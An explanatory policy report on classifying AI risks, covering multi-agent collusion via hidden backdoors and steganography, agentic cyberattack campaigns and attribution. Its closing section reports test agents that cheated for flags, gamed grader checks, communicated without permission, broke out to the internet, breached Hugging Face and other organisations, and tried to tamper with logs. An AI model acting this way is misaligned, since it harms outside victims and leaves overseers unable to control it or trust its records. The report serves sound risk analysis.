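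No single company can interrupt such a sequence. Regulators and courts can change the incentives within a country by setting rules and assigning liability. No equivalent authority exists between countries, so governments have to agree on norms, monitor compliance and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that this is difficult, but they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states sometimes succeed.

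### How far does structural risk extend?

Kilian develops the idea of structural risk by dividing it into three categories. In the first, antecedent structural causes, social forces lead to a dangerous use or release of AI. For example, a company might release an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly because a competitor is close behind. In the second, antecedent AI system causes, the technology changes society, as many people believe social media algorithms have done by increasing political polarisation. The third, harmful feedback loops, is Kilian's main addition. Faster AI development might increase distrust between states, for example, which would lead them to develop AI even faster.

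Kilian admits that deciding which category an event belongs to is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and some of his examples are hard to separate from ordinary misuse. For instance, he lists the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon as an antecedent AI system cause, even though a person is directing the system to do harm.

Structural risk is hard to use as a category because nearly every harm has some structural cause. Kilian accepts that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and notes that some researchers consider most of them inherently structural. If those researchers are right, the category barely distinguishes one AI risk from another. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, considers reserving the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but acknowledges that this boundary would be vague.

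The label can also affect who gets blamed. Commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah argues that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter places negligence between accident and misuse, because a negligent developer intends no harm but can hardly claim bad luck. Calling the Uber crash structural might therefore understate the responsibility of the people who disabled the brake.

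A workable compromise is to list structural risk as the mechanism only when investigators can't trace the harm to one agent or person, and otherwise to record structural pressures separately. The Uber crash would then count as a system failure with commercial pressure as a contributing cause. If a dozen power companies' AI agents all shifted load at once and overloaded a line, officials could classify the overload as structural without excusing anyone.

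### What changes when agents interact

No test of a single agent would reveal the power companies' problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes security in multi-agent systems as "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The paper attributes this partly to agents knowing different things, and partly to networks and shared data that let a small disturbance spread.

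Four patterns are worth distinguishing:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents want the same outcome but get in each other's way. One repair agent restarts a server while another is restoring its files, and both have to begin again.
- **Conflict.** Agents have opposed goals, and the contest itself does damage. Two hospitals' purchasing agents might bid against each other for the same emergency supplies until neither hospital can afford enough.
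- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, each with a hidden backdoor, that post harmless-looking messages on a shared board. They use steganography, the hiding of one message inside another, to plan how to deceive a human user.
- **Cascade.** An error or a malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next.

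Collusion is especially hard to detect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide their coordination so well that an overseer who reads every message can't distinguish it from innocent conversation. If so, keeping fuller logs won't be enough, and operators will also need to limit what the agents can do together.

A Five Eyes scenario shows how a cascade can move from one mechanism to another. A small flaw in how a system assigns work makes its agents repeatedly plan and hand over the same tasks until computing resources run short. Some agents fail and produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. If the tool is malicious, the sequence begins as agent failure and ends as hijacking. Under a rule that hostile interference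 always takes precedence, the incident would count as hijacking, and the original flaw might never get fixed.

Interaction among agents is therefore better treated as a setting than as a fifth mechanism. Collusion is misuse if somebody built the backdoors for that purpose, but agent failure if the agents began colluding on their own. Miscoordination among one company's agents may be a simple design fault, but it is structural when the agents belong to a dozen companies, none of which controls the others.

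The experimental evidence is more limited than the theory. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately included threats that they considered possible but that had not yet been widely observed. Baek and colleagues examined 22 experimental studies with released code, data or other materials, and found that 16 tested single agents and six tested several together. The proportions in this selection may not hold for the whole field.

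The multi-agent results are also hard to generalise. In one study, systems that passed messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable to an attacker who tampered with the messages. In another, which measured how much personal data an attacker could extract, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms. But they suggest that officials shouldn't expect one arrangement to be safest against everything.

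### The Homeland Security division

The US Department of Homeland Security needed categories that the owners of critical infrastructure could use. DHS (2024) announced guidelines for them in April of that year, following an executive order on AI from President Biden. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* attributes the three categories in the guidelines to an earlier risk analysis by CISA:

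- **Attacks using AI.** Attackers use AI to plan, automate, enhance or scale up physical or cyber attacks. This includes using AI to deceive staff.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems.** Attackers manipulate or disable the AI that supports critical infrastructure.
- **Failures in AI design and implementation.** The problem lies in how people planned, built or introduced the system.

According to Alston Privacy, a later DHS framework for critical infrastructure used the same division. This division is practical for infrastructure owners because each part is a different job, probably done by different staff. An electricity company, for example, must defend itself against other people's AI, protect its own AI from attackers, and make sure its own AI works properly.

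The division matches most of the four mechanisms, with one large gap.

| Mechanism | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | DHS |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Attacks using AI |
| Hijacking | Misuse, by somebody other than the owner | Attacks targeting AI systems |
| Agent failure | Accident | Failures in AI design and implementation |
| Structural risk | Structure | No direct equivalent |

The match is looser than it looks in the table. Attacks targeting AI systems include interrupting an AI service, which harms the owner without turning the agent against anybody. Hijacking can also fall into two DHS categories at once. If an intruder takes over the electricity company's agent and uses it to break into a water company, the incident is an attack on AI for the electricity company and an attack using AI for the water company. A national count would need to link the two, or it would record them as unrelated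 events.

The third category also assumes that somebody designed or introduced the system badly. This is a sensible starting point for assigning responsibility, and it fits the electricity company's badly worded goal. It fits less well when a carefully tested agent does something its designers could not reasonably have foreseen.

The absence of a structural category is understandable, since a single company can do little about an arms race or a market-wide pattern of behaviour. A government can do more about these risks and needs a category for them.

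### The five categories of the Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote for organisations that build, buy or run agents, so their five categories concentrate on what can go wrong with those organisations' agents and largely exclude attackers' own agents.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires, or from letting somebody else use its identity. For example, an email assistant might be able to write to every inbox in a ministry.

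Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in setting up the system. In the agencies' scenario, an agent handles customer support requests and looks up account details. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request. Because the company hasn't separated this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker then reaches those too.

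Behaviour risks cover unexpected or harmful conduct by the agent. They include specification gaming, deception and attacks that manipulate the agent. Grouping agent failure with hijacking is awkward for a government because the two may call for different authorities.

The agencies use "structural risks" to mean risks that arise from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term for risks that arise from the incentives and competition around the technical system. An official who merged records from the two sources could put a faulty software connection and an arms race in the same category.

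Accountability risks are difficulties in working out what happened and who was responsible. For example, several agents might contribute to a wrong payment, but each has only a partial log, so investigators can't determine which decision caused it.

The agencies present their procurement scenario, in which an attacker approves payments through a company's agent, as an example of privilege risk. Yet its details would justify putting it in any of the five categories:

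| Category | Detail that would place the case there | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts | Before the attack |
| Design and configuration | The company evaluated permissions only when it first deployed the agent | Before the attack |
| Behaviour | The agent carries out the attacker's crafted requests | During the attack |
| Structural | The attacker enters through a connected tool, and other agents trust the procurement agent's outputs | Before and during the attack |
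| Accountability | The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection | After the attack |

The categories overlap because they describe different kinds of things. Excessive access is a weakness that might exist for years without causing harm. Carrying out a crafted request is part of the attack, and misleading logs affect the investigation afterwards. An official could not tell from any of these categories that the mechanism was hijacking.

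This causes few problems for the guidance's intended readers. A security manager who works through all five categories will find five things to fix, and fixing any of the first three might stop the attack. The company could reduce the agent's access, check permissions at every request, or require a person to approve contract changes. But a government that used the same list to count incidents could count one theft up to five times. Officials could avoid this by assigning each incident a single mechanism and using the five categories as labels for contributing weaknesses, with as many labels as the case needs.

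### Finer technical schemes

Several technical schemes separate the parts of an incident more carefully. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, developed mainly at Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech. Every entry in its risk register must include the system element where the risk originates, one of the three failure modes, and at least one of nine types of resulting harm. Four of the nine concern security, such as harm to data or networks, and five concern safety, such as illegal activity or danger to users.

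In one of the framework's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with repeated, inefficient queries. The element is the agent's ability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the harm is to applications and infrastructure. If an attacker had manipulated the agent into causing the same harm, only the failure mode would change. The framework presents the separation of failure modes from harms as a heuristic for finding risks, not a rigid classification, and advises organisations to leave out combinations that make no sense.

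Baek and colleagues describe each threat along four dimensions, which they write as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the affected surface, the part of the system that the threat compromises, such as memory or tools. B is the trust boundary that the attack crosses, such as the one between an agent and a website. P is the security property that the attack violates, such as confidentiality. A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. The scheme covers 32 families of threats, and a family may have several values on any dimension.

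Two of the multi-agent experiments that Baek and colleagues classify show the advantage. In both, the attack crosses the boundary between agents, but one redirects an agent's behaviour and the other extracts personal data. A list organised by boundary alone would group them together. The fourth dimension is a little odd because it records the state of research rather than a feature of the threat, but it prevents readers from mistaking an untested danger for a demonstrated one. The classification also omits the order of events, so the entry for an attack doesn't show how one step led to the next.

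Kim and colleagues supply that order. They identify seven risks, numbered R1 to R7, which form a cascade in three stages:

| Stage | Risks |
|---|---|
| Entry | R1: the agent takes in material through many interfaces that it can't fully trust |
| Model error | R2: it follows the wrong instructions; R3: data flows where it shouldn't; R4: it hallucinates or makes another mistake |
| Consequence | R5: private data leaks; R6: the agent takes unauthorised actions or corrupts data; R7: it exhausts resources or makes a service unavailable |

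The stages also correspond to choices that designers make. Adding outside data sources, persistent memory and third-party tools increases the risks at entry. Letting the model plan its own workflow increases the risk of model error. Access to sensitive data and the power to change things make the consequences worse. A company could therefore let an agent read the open web but not make payments, accepting more risk at entry in return for less serious consequences.

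The procurement case fits all three schemes, though some entries depend on details that the agencies leave open. One reasonable reading is:

| Scheme | How it would record the procurement case |
|---|---|
| ARC Framework | Business transactions capability; external manipulation; harm to identity and access management |
| Baek and colleagues | Actions and tools; boundary between agent and tool; loss of action and authorisation integrity |
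| Kim and colleagues | Untrusted interface (R1), then wrong instructions (R2), then unauthorised payments (R6) |

The entries are compatible, and an investigator could fill in all three. Kim and colleagues' entry is probably the most useful for deciding where to intervene, because it gives the sequence. An official without technical training would find the ARC entry easier to understand.

OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, also provides practitioners with lists of threats, including a 2026 list for agentic applications. The Five Eyes agencies recommend MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and OWASP's work on generative AI to organisations working out how an attacker might reach their agents. Baek and colleagues used both to capture attack patterns that might not yet have reached the academic literature. These lists help security teams use the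 same name for the same attack. Official statistics that used them would still need to record the mechanism as well.

The technical schemes are less useful for classifying misuse, because their developers mostly set out to protect agents and the people who rely on them. Suppose a criminal gang builds an agent to break into hospitals, and it works perfectly. None of the ARC Framework's three failure modes applies, since the agent hasn't malfunctioned and no outsider has manipulated it. Kim and colleagues' cascade has no starting point either, because the agent is supposed to follow the gang's instructions. A hospital's security team could classify the weakness that let the agent in, but the police would need a separate category for the gang.

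## Which people and states use agents to attack?

A criminal gang that builds an agent to break into hospitals is engaged in misuse, and so is a foreign intelligence service that builds the same agent to copy patients' records. Governments need the actor dimension to tell the two apart. Security agencies generally sort attackers by motive, resources and skill, which produces four broad classes:

| Class | Usual motive | Resources and skill |
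|---|---|---|
| States | Intelligence, influence, the ability to sabotage a rival | Large budgets, specialist staff, time to spend months on one target |
| Criminal groups | Money | Uneven; many buy or rent what they can't build |
| Insiders | Grievance, money or pressure from an outsider | Legitimate access, often with little hacking skill |
| Lone individuals | Money, belief, curiosity or status | Few resources; anything from a beginner to an expert |

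Private companies do much of the daily tracking, and their labels often reach the public first. Microsoft names groups after weather, as Computer Weekly's *Microsoft confirms China link to SharePoint hacks* explains. A "Typhoon" is Chinese, a "Blizzard" Russian, a "Sandstorm" Iranian and a "Sleet" North Korean, while a "Tempest" is a gang that wants money. "Storm" is a temporary label for a group Microsoft is still investigating. The scheme sorts some groups by country and others by motive, so a government's hackers who also steal for profit could fit two labels.

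Jasper Sleet, a North Korean operation, fits three of the four classes. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Jasper Sleet's operatives use AI-made personas, deepfakes and coding assistants to win remote jobs at Western technology firms, and hold three or four jobs at once. They work for a state, earn money by fraud, and have an employee's access once hired. Recording only one class per actor would leave out two of these facts.

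### Why skill used to limit harm

In the DHS formula for attacks, motive mostly determines how likely someone is to attempt an attack, while skill and resources determine how likely it is to succeed. Analysts could once assume that lack of skill kept most people with hostile motives fairly harmless. A serious intrusion took a team of experts many hours, and such teams spent their time on valuable targets.

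Florian Roth, a security researcher cited in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, thinks agents remove the protection of being too minor to interest skilled attackers. Computing power is cheap enough for an attacker to have an agent search a minor organisation's forgotten systems, which previously only crude automated scans would have reached. A regional electricity company, for example, now gets close attention that no skilled team would have given it.

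Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas agents in one recent campaign issued more than 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The extra volume would matter even if the agents were no more skilled than the person. Suppose a gang succeeds against 2% of its targets. If it attacks ten organisations a month, it can expect one break-in every five months. If agents let it attack 200 a month at the same success rate, it can expect four break-ins a month.

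Agents may also raise the success rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that they can do work that normally takes a team of sophisticated hackers, such as searching through large amounts of stolen data, and concludes that less sophisticated criminal groups, as well as states, could run large attacks. In October 2025, Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, warned that AI was helping mid-tier criminals come close to the capability of a state, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025).

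### The GTG-1002 campaign

A state was behind the first well-documented cyberattack campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent, if Anthropic is right about who ran it. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and considered it a Chinese state-sponsored actor. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's memo on Anthropic's report, explains that the attackers built their own scaffolding around the model, mostly from commercial or open-source parts. The resulting agent carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, while people selected the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved further actions.

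The percentage measures how much of the work the agent did, not how much it controlled. People did the remaining 10 to 20%, which included choosing the victims. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the operators seem to be approvers (L4), because the agent did the work between decisions that people made. Some of the agent's work was also worthless. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally overstated its findings or made up data, so the attackers had to check any success it claimed.

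Outsiders have little evidence for checking Anthropic's account of the campaign. Its impact is unknown, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The service still considers the campaign an escalation from the "vibe hacking" Anthropic had described a month earlier, in which people directed the operations.

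Attacks under that older arrangement, in which a person directs the AI, can do plenty of damage. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work across hundreds of servers. CSIS stresses that this person directed every stage. If incidents were recorded only by degree of automation, the Mexican case would rank below GTG-1002, even though one person did what might previously have taken a team.

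### The Taiwan intrusions

In July 2026, attackers used agents against the government of Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream described the campaign on 12 August without naming the victim, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan. According to the newspaper's account, as summarised in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), eight agents mapped 21 government systems over four days and changed their approach whenever something blocked them. The attackers built the tool entirely from publicly available agents.

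The attackers took over at least 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but it isn't clear how far they got. *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions only a scan of the nuclear agency for weaknesses, so officials should not record the incident as a breach without more evidence.

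Accounts also differ on how much the agents did alone. Paganini thinks the operation looks like the first fully autonomous, end-to-end AI attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which investigated it, found a mixture of manual work and agents such as OpenClaw. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must still have chosen the victim and set the objective. The ministry's description deserves more weight than the claim of full autonomy because the ministry had access to the affected systems. Dream says it recovered the agents' complete workspace, but it declined to share the data with Reuters.

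Nobody has publicly established who the operator was. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. Dream's researchers noticed that internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which suggests a connection to China, but they didn't name a group.

### Agentic offensive frameworks

By the autumn, attackers no longer needed to assemble an agent themselves, because they could use an agentic offensive framework, which is ready-made scaffolding that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. The best known, ARTEX, has no model of its own, so users connect it to a provider of their choice. Its developer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays or permits somebody to look for weaknesses in its defences. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

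The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the bureau said attackers had used the framework since at least August, in sectors including government, defence, energy, health care and finance. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also warned that the framework lets people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once.

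Three campaigns give a better idea of who these people are.

| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries | About 140 compromised by CrowdStrike's estimate; further activity confirmed at nine |
| Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to China | Hundreds of organisations, partly through the IT company ConnectWise | Most attempts failed, but many organisations lost control of privileged accounts |
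| Probably one person in China | South Korean financial firms | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |

CrowdStrike's count of 140 organisations includes some where it has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The nine are organisations where it confirmed what the attackers did once inside, such as installing a backdoor, so the two numbers measure different things. Reports of the FBI alert also disagree about what happened to the customers affected through ConnectWise. NDTV Profit reports attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of them, whereas The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that the attackers gained access. An official who relied on the second report could wrongly record all the attempts as breaches.

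In the largest campaign, Vapor Panda's human operator directed the agents in Mandarin, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop. His colleagues had also seen extortion gangs using the ARTEX framework since late August, weeks after its release.

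CISA followed with its own alert on 30 November. It had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but according to MeriTalk it didn't say how many. CrowdStrike reported about 45 agentic attacks in September and 126 in most of October. These figures cover only what one company observed, and the rise may partly reflect analysts learning what to look for.

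### Speed and scale, but not tactics

According to CISA's alert, the frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, so more organisations come under attack and each attacker tries a wider variety of routes. CISA says the attackers' tactics and the vulnerabilities they target stay the same, which matters a good deal for classification. Meyers drew a similar conclusion from the Vapor Panda case, telling the Korea JoongAng Daily that organisations with good monitoring can still detect such attacks (*China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*).

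If CISA is right, a typology can classify agentic attacks as misuse and describe them with the existing vocabulary for intrusions, so it doesn't need a new mechanism. Officials still need to revise their estimates of likelihood, because those depend on how many attacks a group of a given size can carry out.

Attacks at greater scale can still overwhelm a defence that was adequate before. Roth observes that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body quoted by Help Net Security, found that response teams set up for one incident were facing attacks at several sites at once. A national agency that can help five utilities in a week would struggle to help fifteen on the same day, even if every intrusion were of a familiar type.

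### How close are attackers to full autonomy?

Some researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for a system far more capable than ARTEX. A HACCA would plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would perform as well as a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly as well as an intelligence agency.

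The definition requires two sets of capabilities. The offensive set covers the attack, including getting into a well-defended network, staying there and avoiding detection. The operational set covers what the attacker needs to keep operating, which is to run its own infrastructure, coordinate many copies of itself, obtain computing power and money, survive attempts to shut it down, and adapt. A human hacking group has offices, salaries and managers for this. An agent that can break into a bank but stops when somebody cancels its account with a model provider has only the offensive set.

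Compared with that definition, the attacks of 2026 look like this:

| A HACCA would | What attackers have done |
|---|---|
| Work without continuous human oversight | Vapor Panda's operator steered the agents; Taiwan's ministry found a mixture of manual and agent work |
| Keep going for weeks or months | The Taiwan campaign lasted four days; CrowdStrike followed Vapor Panda's for 11 |
| Defeat well-defended networks | Some ministries fell, but ARTEX does best against neglected systems and most of Storm-0940's attempts failed |
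| Obtain its own computing power and money | Thieves used stolen access to AI models to power the search for more |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed |

The fourth row is the most surprising case. Amazon's researchers recorded a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to pay for their next searches. The Vanguard USA quotes Amazon as calling this "self-sustaining". The agents supplied only one resource for themselves, however, and there is no sign that they operated without people. Amazon attributes the activity to several groups linked to China, which were presumably still running it.

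Offensive capabilities seem to be further along. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could each complete a simulated network intrusion of many steps without human help. A simulated intrusion is easier to test than months of undetected work in a real network, and the result doesn't show whether either model could earn enough money to keep itself running.

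The forecast that accompanies the definition puts the first feasible HACCAs at around 2028 to 2030. It extends two measured trends, in which AI models' abilities doubled every seven months on software tasks and every eight months on cyber tasks. It assumes that these trends will continue and that success on test tasks translates into real operations, neither of which is certain. If the doubling time were half as long, the wait from 2026 would be one to two years instead of two to four.

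Offensive capabilities may arrive earlier than forecast and operational ones later, because the forecast extends trends in skill at tasks, not in the ability to keep an operation running. For now, officials could in principle identify a person or group behind each of these attacks. Attacks by a HACCA whose operators had lost control of it would have no such person or group behind them.

### Do moderately skilled groups gain most, or states?

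CSIS, relying partly on an assessment by CrowdStrike, thinks that moderately capable attackers gain most from AI. Groups such as Akira, a criminal gang that has hit more than 250 organisations, know enough to check a model's output and correct it, but they lacked the staff to work quickly and on a large scale. Beginners gain less because they often can't recognise a model's mistakes. The most advanced states also gain less, in this view, because AI only refines what they could already do. When the Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into malware, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in its effectiveness.

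The ARTEX campaigns, which came after CSIS published this analysis, weaken the part about states. CrowdStrike already considered Vapor Panda sophisticated, but agents let it attack hundreds of organisations at once, which is a large gain even if its methods stayed the same. IAPS had already argued after GTG-1002 that states could run continuous operations against many targets. States may also recover faster after they are exposed. According to Lawfare, hackers who have learned to speed up their development work with AI can be expected to return relatively quickly with better tools.

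The South Korean case supports the other side. The person who attacked the banks combined agents with some conventional hacking ability and stole data on tens of thousands of people within a few weeks. Yet the attacker does not appear to have been an elite operator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the same person left working files on an open server and typed personal details into a session with an AI model. The attacker also asked Claude for help finding somewhere to sell the data.

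Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain. Moderately skilled groups probably gain the most capability per group, since agents bring them closer to the level of the best. States may gain the most intelligence in total, because they have more analysts to use it and more targets they want to spy on. Because security companies write about the attacks they detect, and careless thieves are easier to detect than careful spies, the published cases can't show how much each gains relative to the other.

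The increase in the number of capable attackers is the more urgent change for national security planning. Governments have long assumed that only a few foreign intelligence services could break into a ministry or an energy company, and have built their defences around them. They have had less reason to prepare for a thief with rented software who reaches the same network by accident and doesn't understand what its computers control.

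### Why attribution gets harder

Attribution means establishing who was behind an attack. Analysts traditionally look for habits, such as a distinctive coding style, mistakes typical of one native language, or activity that stops for one country's public holidays. CSIS explains that AI can remove all of these clues. Models write code in much the same style for everyone, produce fluent text in any language, and can work at any hour.

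Shared tools also make attackers harder to identify. Software that a group wrote for itself is evidence against that group when it is found on a victim's network, but ARTEX doesn't point to any one attacker because state-linked groups, extortion gangs and at least one individual all use it. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, and the true number is probably much higher. The framework behind the Taiwan intrusions also has more than one user. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* mentions a separate Chinese-speaking individual who was using it to scan for vulnerabilities.

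The model an attacker rents is also weak evidence of who the attacker is. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because they are capable, cheap and unlikely to refuse a request that mentions penetration testing. Those qualities would appeal to a criminal in any country. An attacker can also divide the work among providers, as the attacker of the South Korean banks did with DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Claude, so that each provider sees only part of it. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the account leads investigators to another victim. If a group runs an open model on its own computers, as Vapor Panda may have done, no provider has any records to hand over.

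Hackers linked to China hide behind networks of compromised home routers and smart devices. Several groups may also share the same network, so tracing an attack back to it may not identify the group responsible.

Agents, however, create evidence that older tools did not, because they work from written instructions and keep notes, often in plain language. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's commands to its agents were labeled "human instruction". Dream reconstructed the Taiwan campaign from the agents' workspace, and investigators traced the attacker of the South Korean banks largely through saved sessions. Anthropic could observe GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's own service. AI may also help investigators, and CyberScoop reports that the FBI's cyber strategy includes AI tools to map attackers' infrastructure and support attribution.

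This evidence is limited because careful attackers will learn to delete their agents' notes, and anybody can type an instruction in Chinese. A message in simplified Chinese is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese speaker was involved, and even weaker evidence that the Chinese government was. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, which makes China a natural suspect but doesn't show that it was responsible in July.

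### What to record while the attacker is unknown

Officials often have to act before they know who the attacker is, but much of the early response is the same for any attacker. For example, CISA's advice on these frameworks is to reduce what is exposed to the internet, limit permissions, divide networks into segments and practise the response.

The attacker's identity starts to matter when a government decides what to do beyond the victim's network. Police can arrest an individual if that person's country cooperates. A government may respond to a foreign intelligence service with sanctions, indictments or a diplomatic protest, but protesting to the wrong country would be a serious embarrassment. Knowing the type of attacker also helps predict what they will do next. A thief will probably try to sell the data, so customers need a warning, while a spy may try to stay inside the network for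 years.

A single field marked "state", "criminal" or "unknown" serves these decisions poorly, because investigators usually learn some things about an attacker long before others. Separate entries would preserve what they know:

| Case | Location or language | Motive | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Overseas; messages in simplified Chinese | Unknown, though the targets suggest espionage | Not established |
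| South Korean banks | Chinese speaker, probably in China | Money | Not established |
| Vapor Panda | Linked to China; instructions in Mandarin | Probably espionage, judging by the targets | CrowdStrike considers it a state actor |

Each entry should give a level of confidence and name whoever made the judgement. For example, CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the bank attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Phrases such as "China-linked" and "China-nexus" also need clarifying before anyone enters them, since they can mean anything from a government unit to a person who lives in China. Microsoft's use of "Storm" is a reasonable precedent for leaving a judgement open. Its analysts suspected that the group Storm-2603 was Chinese and knew that it had worked with ransomware gangs, but said they couldn't yet assess its aims.

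These entries identify the people and states behind attacks, so the name of the tool doesn't belong in them. JADEPUFFER broke into an AI platform and went on to extort money over a database, and Tenable calls it the first documented "agentic threat actor". That label describes how somebody carried out the extortion but doesn't identify who expected to be paid.

Officials can no longer treat the breadth of a campaign as a sign that a state is behind it. Few others once had the staff to attack 200 organisations in a fortnight, but one operator with a rented model may now be able to do so. Officials should classify the attacker in a campaign of that scale as "unknown" until they have other evidence.

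## What if no person intended the harm?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An official who had recorded the attacker as "unknown" would have had to change the entry to "none", because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

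Three similar cases, involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and an Australian government website, became public over the next two months. All four are examples of a type of agent failure called unsanctioned action. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior".

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyber attacks. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had ever given a correct answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they set up a shared message board, reached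 the internet and looked for solutions in other organisations' systems.

Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. They had also read the test's published code, which checks whether an agent found the flag by the intended method, and they spent days trying to pass that check. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't include the check, so the break-ins didn't raise the agents' scores.

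Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that some tried to tamper with logs.

Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

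OpenAI attributes the attack partly to the models and partly to weaknesses in its own precautions. The models cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running during this test. The company thinks the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

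### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Each exercise required the models to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a flag. Their instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

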